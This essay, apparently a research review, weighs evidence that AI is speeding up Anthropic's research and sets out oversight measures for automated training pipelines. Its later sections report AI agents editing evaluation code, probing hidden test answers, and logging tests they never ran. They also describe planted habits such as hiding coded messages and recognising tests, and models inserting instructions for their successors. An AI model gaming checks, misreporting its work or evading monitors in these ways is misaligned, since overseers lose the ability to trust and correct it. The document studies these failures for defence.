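One unusually good model can also make an index rise faster for a while. The obvious candidate is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic calculated that it was 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models. That trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later but was less capable, was only 1.0 point above the trend, within the margin of error. Anthropic attributed the Mythos jump to human research.

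Mowshowitz thinks the data from public models can fairly be read as showing a single step up with Mythos and otherwise progress at the old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this reading out. METR also found that the newer internal models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a one-time jump.

Both could be true. When dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper trend, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the steeper trend ten weeks after the first Mythos model gave 1.69. These are quick fits by a reader who did not have METR's data, so they are much weaker evidence than the assessment, but they show that the same points are compatible with a smaller lasting acceleration.

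The baseline is another weakness. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. If a more typical early rate were 19 points a year instead of 15, for example, the recent rate of 29 points would be a speed-up of about 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

METR also lists reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects on real work. Model 2 may be an example. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI but scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The test doesn't measure progress smoothly, since Mythos 5 came out later than Mythos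 Preview and scored lower. But a model built mainly for internal research could easily be more useful for that work than a general index suggests.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic could have sped up because it used more computing power, hired more people, found better data or had a good idea that would have come anyway. METR ruled out only the first of these with confidence, because it found that training compute had not begun to grow faster.

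Compute still mattered. But if a company triples its training compute every year, the extra compute helps each year's models in the same way before and after the trend changes, so something else has to account for the steeper slope. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely because new ideas get harder to find, so doubling the pace without faster growth in compute should require a big increase in some other input. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

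METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In late 2025, other causes probably played a large role. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

The twofold pace and the 80% share give a rough estimate of the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster capabilities improve than they would without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be speeding up its progress by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the pace is 1.3 times the old one, and 2.1 if it is 3 times. These figures leave out any help AI gave before October 2025, so the full effect may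 be somewhat larger.

Hiring is the most visible alternative explanation. According to dprkay, two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mention hiring, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. The published report describes another researcher's favoured explanation only as a "redacted non-AI factor". Readers cannot tell how much weight this factor deserves, so they have little way of checking METR's 80%.

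The interviews do help explain how AI could speed up the work. According to Brinsa, one researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take one or two days. With AI help, they now try many more ideas. METR heard that AI mainly assists people in this way and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that this would soon change. As Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish put it, METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

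### Why twelve times as productive doesn't mean twelve times as fast

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji reactions on how much the best internal model helped them. In October, they answered on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This was twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

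METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into them, and because it is hard to estimate how long a task would have taken without a tool one uses all day. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already criticised the company's surveys for their small sample and for the coarseness and framing of their questions (METR, 2026). It also pointed to its own earlier research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their speed.

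Even if every answer were accurate, the company wouldn't progress 12 times as fast. Suppose a project took ten days, five for writing code and five for waiting while a model trained. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, it takes less than half a day, but the training still takes five. The project now takes about 5.4 days, which is 1.8 times as fast as before. The researcher can start other projects during the wait, but those need computing power too, and more experiments don't always produce more useful results.

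A twelvefold gain at the keyboard is therefore compatible with a twofold gain for the company. But the polls are weak evidence for any particular figure, because the same answers would also fit a company that was progressing only slightly faster than before.

### Why Anthropic's September finding is out of date

As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. That finding predates some of the most important data. METR's analysis includes Model 4, which Anthropic finished training only in September or October. The estimates rose as newer models were added to the calculation.

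| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up research significantly, but by less than 2 times |
| August | Private version of the same report | Just below 2 times, plausibly more |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| November | METR's AECI trend | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
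| November | METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

The August figures in the table measure how much AI helps, while METR's measure how much faster the models improve for any reason. The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is easier to interpret, because Infobae reports that METR attributes it to including newer unreleased models. METR's interval still contains values well below 2, so the benchmark trend doesn't establish a doubling, but the September finding is no longer good evidence that one hasn't happened.

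The two August reports also show how much wording can matter. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

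According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nonetheless agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, though it found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. "Less than two" was a defensible summary of Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not tell from it how close that guess was to two or how uncertain the company was about it.

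### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Many of the findings did depend on redacted evidence. METR admits that the public must therefore rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

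McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's safety policy on scaling, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons, and promised it would publish its own analysis within weeks.

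His argument is reasonable for the details of a training method. If one change to Anthropic's methods had saved a lot of computing power, publishing it could help every competitor. Some of the evidence on what caused the speed-up could probably be published without that risk, although an outsider can't be sure. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping this information private, regardless of safety, and was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report appeared.

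The redactions particularly affect METR's finding about obstacles to further progress, because Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. It said that it wasn't confident in this result and that its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but wants Congress to subpoena the full report of about 100 pages.

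A heavily redacted outside assessment is still much better than a company's own summary. METR chose what to ask for, made its own estimate and said publicly that the estimate in Anthropic's August report was too low. Readers who trust METR's judgement have good reason to believe that Anthropic's progress has accelerated substantially, but without that trust they have little more than a graph of benchmark scores to go on.

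### Benchmarks and ordinary research work

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Research also involves messier work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running or recognising when a surprising result comes from a bug. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did well at engineering and badly at this kind of judgement. So Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on the index while their usefulness in open-ended research improves more slowly.

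Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this has happened across the industry. He compares forecasts of the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that agents could handle in OpenAI's own work at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them.

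Unlike benchmark scores, Naam's evidence bears directly on what agents do at work. But staff choose which tasks to give an agent, so if they begin to trust it with messier problems of the same length, its success rate may stay flat even as it improves. Naam's criticism also applies little to Anthropic, since he uses hardly any of its data. He explains that the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. OpenAI has released more data on everyday use, while Anthropic gave an outside group deeper access and hid much of what that group found.

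Testing the models directly avoids the need for company records, but it has become more difficult. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure models that succeed at work taking a person more than 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research and concluded that these abilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The results support the view that AI can contribute more to research than before. They can't show how much faster any company is progressing, and they leave out models that only the companies can use.

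Longer tests are expensive to build, because someone has to invent tasks that take days, find experts to attempt them and decide what counts as success. AECI also depends increasingly on the hardest tests, because once a model scores 98% on a benchmark, even a much better model can gain at most two more points. If those hardest tests are unusual in some way, the measured pace of progress will be unusual too.

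In November, OpenAI suggested perplexity as a measure that doesn't require tasks. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, and called on other developers to do the same so that the industry could use the measure to track and control its pace. Perplexity is calculated from a model's average penalty for predicting the next token in a text. If the average penalty is L, the perplexity is e^L, so a penalty of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4 and a penalty of 1.9 gives 6.7. A lower perplexity means that the model predicts the text better.

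A program can compute perplexity exactly, without anyone judging whether an answer is good. The companies would need to use the same text, keep it out of their training data and adjust for differences in how their models divide text into tokens. The larger limitation is that perplexity describes a model before post-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made its large gains in competition maths through reinforcement learning alone, so its base model's perplexity would not have shown them.

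## Whether faster research would keep accelerating

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as before, but an estimate for one date can't show whether the pace is still rising. The pace could have doubled once, when agents took over most of the coding, and could now hold steady or fall as the easier ideas run out. It could also keep rising if each model speeds up work on the next by more than that work gets harder. Outside observers would see much the same thing in either case during the first year.

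In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call the second case self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities improve faster and faster even if the company gets no extra staff or computing power. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that would, in theory, reach infinity by a fixed date. Many others use it for any sudden leap in AI capabilities.

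### The growth model

Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when it takes half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In a standard model from the economics of innovation, the growth rate of A is

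g = k · R^a · A^(−b).

R is research effort, k is a constant, and a measures how strongly the growth rate responds to effort. With a = 0.5, four times the effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, a company has to keep adding effort just to hold g constant. If AI supplies the effort, better software brings more effort with it. Suppose R grows as A^c. Then

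g = k · A^(ac − b),

so growth speeds up if ac is greater than b and slows down if it is smaller. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(ac − b). The table uses a = 0.5 and c = 1, and assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | b = 0.3 | b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate per doubling | +15% | −13% |
| Time for the fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
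| Total time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20 years |

With b = 0.3, the formula gives infinite efficiency in less than eight years, because the times taken by all future doublings add up to less than that. The formula must therefore stop holding before then. With b = 0.7, software still becomes about 1,000 times as efficient, but it takes much longer.

Ideas get harder to find in both columns, so showing that they do doesn't settle whether research would keep accelerating. The answer depends on whether b is larger or smaller than ac. Nobody has measured any of the three exponents well, and they may change as AI improves.

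### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour speed-up

The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) used the doubled pace to estimate how much AI is speeding up the researchers themselves, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

Cotra assumes that AI has roughly doubled the overall rate of progress, and that progress comes from software efficiency multiplied by training compute, so their growth rates add. METR found that training compute had not begun to grow faster, so software has to account for the whole increase. If the two used to contribute equally, the rate of software progress has to triple, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra widens her range to between 2 and 3 times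 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The third assumption concerns experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra treats labour and experimental compute as equally important:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute).

If experimental compute stays on its old path, doubling software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

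Her last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She estimates that after several months of faster progress, the necessary labour speed-up would be about ten times. If the acceleration is more recent than she assumes, or good ideas are running out slowly, this correction is smaller.

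She compares the result to each researcher getting ten days of work done in one day. This would achieve more than having ten times the staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The third assumption matters most. The table shows how the answer changes with the weight given to labour in software progress, where experimental compute has the remaining weight. It covers METR's range for the overall pace, assumes that software and training compute previously contributed equally, and leaves out the last step.

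| Overall progress | Software progress | Labour speed-up, weight 0.7 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 2.6 times | 4.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 4.8 times | 9 times | 39 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times | 214 times |

Nobody at Anthropic claims to work 39 times as fast, so if experiments depend that heavily on computing power, something other than AI labour must explain much of the doubling. That dependence would also limit further acceleration. Doubling labour again would raise software progress by 41% if labour has a weight of 0.5, but by only 23% if its weight is 0.3. Extra labour would add nothing if every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test and the chips are already fully used.

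Anthropic may also have given its researchers more chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, posted on 28 November, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy the computing power to test them. He uses weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If both rise threefold, software progress triples, and the labour speed-up is 3 instead of 9. Tadepalli concludes that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration, whereas METR guessed 80%. An incentive to buy chips doesn't prove that Anthropic bought them, but his objection shows that Cotra's calculation requires both training compute and compute for experiments to have stayed on their old growth paths.

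Cotra notes that her figure of about ten fits the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in polls. The agreement adds little support, because METR considered those polls very weak evidence and her method allows values from about 2 to well over 20.

She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Compounding here means that ac > b. Even a true tenfold speed-up wouldn't show that this condition holds, because AI could have made researchers ten times as fast while the next improvement in AI adds much less.

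### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the condition directly. Dividing ac > b by b gives

(a/b) × c > 1.

a/b can be roughly estimated from past growth rates. When growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The researchers assume that both have roughly tripled every year, which gives an a/b of about 1.

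They split c into two links, one from software to capability and one from capability back to research. Data from Epoch AI suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which is roughly 15% per point.

To see how close AI is to that, the researchers compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the earlier model came out, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and the researchers think even this is too high. By this estimate, the feedback loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be for research to keep accelerating.

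The conclusion could change with different estimates of growth in software efficiency or research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. Using that figure instead of a tripling makes a/b about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a 9% return would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has therefore been growing much faster than the researchers assumed, each unit of it has achieved less, which raises the threshold.

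The 9% per point is also an average over more than a year, while the question is how much the next point adds. Cunningham and colleagues expect that amount to be rising. They published their estimate before METR's assessment and before Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain. Using a twelvefold gain instead of a fourfold one over the same 16 points would raise the result almost exactly to the threshold. But the newer models also score higher, so the gain should be spread over more than 16 points, which would lower the result.

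Two of the researchers, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR. In a July note (METR, 2026), they call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They don't appear to have published a new estimate since METR's assessment came out.

The paper also explains how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can never make the whole process more than twice as efficient. The same limit applied, on a smaller scale, to Google's faster kernel. The researchers call this kind of acceleration a growth spurt, and it stalls unless AI also starts to speed up progress on the other part.

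A second possibility is that AI becomes much better at optimising algorithms, while its broader abilities improve more slowly because they depend on scarce data. Progress on benchmarks could then accelerate without much change in the wider economy. A third possibility is that new algorithms work well only with more computing power. Past progress suggests this, though developers may simply have looked for such algorithms because their supply of chips kept growing.

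Better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips for training and experiments. Even if better software alone could not keep research accelerating, better software and more chips together could, although building data centres takes longer than copying software.

### Autonomy, hardware and time for testing

Two sceptical estimates disagree widely on how much stronger the loop would have to be to sustain itself. Naam argued in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough.

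Part of Naam's case comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. The length of task they could complete 80% of the time stayed at about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026. Benchmark scores suggested that one of OpenAI's models should manage about four hours. Naam also points out that, in Anthropic's records, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none of them entirely by itself.

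This is good evidence that AI cannot yet run a laboratory alone. It is weaker evidence about the loop, because research effort can rise with AI capability while people remain involved, as they do at Anthropic.

Naam's estimate also predates METR's figures. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, one of his arguments was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's assessment considerably weakens that argument, at least for Anthropic. Naam has since written that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe, but he doesn't appear to have revised his estimate in response to METR.

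Peter Bentley objects that self-improvement also depends on better hardware and real-world testing. He was commenting in Live Science on experiments such as A-Evolve-Training, in which an AI system modestly improved a model with 30 billion weights over four rounds. He made these comments before METR published its figures, and he doesn't appear to have addressed the figures since.

He overstates the case on hardware. In the growth model, progress can accelerate on a fixed set of chips as long as *ac* exceeds *b*. But scarce chips reduce *a*, which makes the condition harder to meet.

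His point about testing is stronger. If every new model needs three months of training and tests before it can help with the next, there can be at most four generations a year, however capable the models become. Each generation might still bring a bigger improvement than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies the time each generation takes as a neglected factor, and describes growth that is faster than exponential but would not become infinite by any fixed date. It also finds that true runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest.

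But companies decide how long to test their models, and competition gives them a reason to test for less time. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* warns that each faster round of development leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Several prominent forecasters moved their predictions earlier after METR's assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls that date an outlier and reports that most people who worry about such risks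 expect them in a few years. These forecasters belong to a small community and are reacting to the same heavily redacted report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's records of how much of its research Claude leads. Mowshowitz reports that, on this projection, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. The forecast depends on a short series of ratings that Anthropic's own models produced, and on the remaining tasks being no harder to hand over than the first ones.

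In May, before METR's assessment, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without people. Research might still not accelerate if the system worked no faster than the researchers it replaced, or if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew fast enough to offset any gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat full automation and self-sustaining acceleration as separate events.

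The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects both, according to Noahpinion. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where models can check their answers and practise thousands of times. An automated researcher that worked day and night at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week. In Cotra's formula, 50 times the labour raises software progress about sevenfold if experimental compute stays the same. Patel's forecast therefore depends on research being easy to check and on the supply of chips. The agents that wrote poor papers for Kirgis and colleagues struggled with the parts of research that are hardest to check.

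Naam expects very rapid progress but no runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. Noahpinion reports that they found that AI progress was accelerating but that each unit of progress required more research spending, and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

Expectations about acceleration can quickly go out of date. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute, which combines software efficiency with training compute, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, said 8%. A threefold acceleration is now the upper end of METR's range for Anthropic in 2026, although METR measured that with benchmark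 scores.

Better data could narrow these disagreements. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The first two would help estimate a/b, and the third would show how much research effort rises with each better model. Companies could release much of this as totals, without describing the methods behind them.

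## What a check on these pipelines has to cover

In all the cases described so far, people kept control of some steps and handed over others. The table shows who did what in each case. "A fixed rule" means that people chose a rule beforehand and a program applied it.

| Case | Who set the goal | Who made the data or change | Who or what graded it | Who decided to keep it | Did the improved system run the next round? |
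|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | People | GPT-3 | A filter for near-duplicates | A fixed rule | No |
| Constitutional AI | People | Mostly the model in training | A model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | People | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | People | Earlier models in the chain, with some human rewriting | Programs, models and people | People | Yes, in handovers that engineers planned |
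| Absolute Zero | People | The model | A program | A fixed rule | Yes |
| SEAL | People | The model | Questions with known answers | A fixed rule | Yes, for two rounds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | People | The agent | A coding benchmark | A fixed rule | Yes, with the same underlying model |
| AlphaEvolve | People | Gemini models | A program that people wrote | A fixed rule during the search | Not shown |
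| AIDE² | People | Weco's production agent | Hidden test data | A fixed rule | Only in a separate test |
| PostTrainBench | People | The agent | Mostly programs, plus a model that looks for cheating | The agent, which picks the model to submit | No |
| RSI-Dojo and RSI-Prime | People | Agents, in earlier runs | Programs and models | Filters that people designed | No |
| Agents on weak supervision | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | A program | People | No |
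| Agents on ten alignment failures | People | Claude Opus 4.8 | Programs, with Claude models as monitors | People, by rules set beforehand | No |
| Sonnet 5 training an early Opus 4.8 | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mainly a Claude model | People | No |
| Agents on open-ended research | People | Claude Opus 4.8 | The original researchers | People, who rejected both papers | No |
| Anthropic's own research | People | Claude and staff | Automatic reviews and staff | Staff | Yes, with people directing it |

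People set the goal in all 15 cases. In Absolute Zero, SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the improved system ran the next round without anyone approving each step, but people had chosen the grader, which stayed fixed. At DeepSeek and Anthropic, models also did part of the grading, and people decided what went on to the next stage. In no case did people hand over the goal, the grading and the final decision together. This fits OpenAI's statement, reported in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today".

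A person's approval can mean very little if they don't understand what they are approving. When Claude "leads" a task at Anthropic, a person supervises the work and approves the result, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that this doesn't require the person to understand the work. To approve a new model responsibly, people need to know which models shaped it, whether its test scores can be trusted and how it behaves outside the tests. They also need reviewers who can keep up with the work and catch each other's mistakes, and a way to stop the work.

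### Lineage records

A lineage record lists the models that wrote, filtered or graded another model's training data. Filters can miss traits that a teacher model passes on through data unrelated to those traits, so a developer who finds a fault in one model needs to know which other models learned from it.

Talking to the teacher may not reveal the fault either. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of models with planted habits, includes one trained to hide coded messages about AI welfare in its output. It does this only when it believes it is writing synthetic data, so nobody would notice in an ordinary chat. The researchers planted that habit, but something similar has happened by accident. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour, including one in which models had inserted instructions for future versions of themselves, according to The Standard's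 *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026).

A record for the six small students of DeepSeek's R1 would have to cover R1-Zero, the other models that wrote, rewrote or judged training examples, and the older model that wrote tests for programming problems. It would also have to name the base model behind each of these, because traits pass more easily between models that share a base model. A useful entry would give the model's exact version, its prompt, the filter, what the filter removed, and a fingerprint of the data, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A developer who discovers a faulty teacher could then look up its students, the models that learned from those students, and so on.

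The software that runs the training should write this record, because an agent's own account may be wrong. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents produced a log of tests it had never run. In PostTrainBench, agents may pick a teacher model in the middle of a run without asking anyone, so a list people draw up at the start would soon be incomplete.

Even an honest record has gaps where the developer doesn't know who wrote the text. Web pages rarely identify the model that wrote them, and a data vendor can name the wrong one. A record can show which student models to examine, but not whether a trait passed to them. Developers currently disclose much less than such a record would contain, usually naming one teacher model at most. Outsiders may soon see more at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company agreed in November to give four independent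 assessors access to training data and model checkpoints.

### Grading that the agent can't influence

A training agent shouldn't be able to see or change the tests used to decide whether to accept its work. Agents have already trained on test questions and edited evaluation software. AIDE²'s agent patched a faulty scoring script even though the test data was hidden.

Hiding the test answers is not enough if the agent gets an exact score after every attempt. Some of the agents working on weak supervision changed one answer at a time and compared the scores. On a test with 200 yes-or-no questions, this reveals every answer after at most 201 submissions.

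Developers can make this harder by limiting the number of submissions and rounding the scores. If the score is rounded to the nearest five percentage points, changing one answer in 200 will usually leave it the same. An even safer option is to keep a second test on a separate system, run it once at the end and never show the agent the result. Once developers use that second test to choose between versions, it is no longer independent, and they need a new one.

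Agents can also find the answers on the internet. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages and simulated websites instead of the live internet, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI did this mainly to protect outside systems, but the change should also stop agents from looking up solutions.

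Such isolation is hard to maintain. An OpenAI security engineer explained that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off completely would practically require moving research teams into them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company has its strongest models try to escape from the new system. This is a good test of containment if the models try as hard in the exercise as they would outside it.

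### Auditing the student

A student model can pass every test its developer planned and still have a habit that nobody thought to test for. Auditors look for such habits without knowing in advance what they are. To measure how well audits work, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted habits. Some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and others make up citations about AI safety.

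The researchers taught half the models their habit through 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents that describe the habit. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method for half of each group.

An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about that model's habit. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model normally, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time.

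| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts that make the model continue a raw text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make it write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Many openings that the model must use to begin its reply | 51.6% |
| Records of test conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering vectors that push the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work by taking the model out of its usual role. One of the planted habits was to give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When it made the models write the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew to test for that. It then found the habit in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 audits of another.

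Audits succeeded much less often on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These results are probably more relevant for a company worried about a model that hides something well.

Repeating an audit helps less than it may seem to, because repeated audits tend to miss the same habits. If each audit instead had an independent 22.2% chance of success, five would find the habit just over 70% of the time. Five audits also produce 50 guesses, and outside an experiment nobody would know which one is right. All 56 models had a planted habit, so the results don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model.

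People have sometimes done better. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a model's hidden aim of exploiting its reward, but in another, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that underperformed on purpose. A stronger investigating agent would probably also beat Haiku 4.5. However, the researchers warn that a habit planted through narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually in a large pipeline.

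Models that recognise tests make all of this harder. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations where it could gain from doing so, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 90% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is only 1%. Training it on the remaining failures could make matters worse, because it might just get better at recognising tests.

Developers can measure how often a model suspects it is being tested, and can reject changes that make it more suspicious, as Anthropic's researchers did when Sonnet 5 trained the early Opus 4.8. They can also use steering vectors to make the model act as if it were in normal use. But steering can mislead an audit. In *AuditBench*, models steered with honesty vectors often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigating agent wasted time following these up.

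Watching a model do real work largely avoids the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring it. The drawback is that the model already has access to real systems when the failures appear.

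### How much people can review

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, each of which makes one change a day to code, data or training settings. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing every change takes 5,000 hours a day, which would require 625 people working eight-hour days.

The company could instead review a random 2%, or 600 changes, which takes between 12 and 13 people. If 50 of the day's changes are bad, the chance of finding at least one is

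1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

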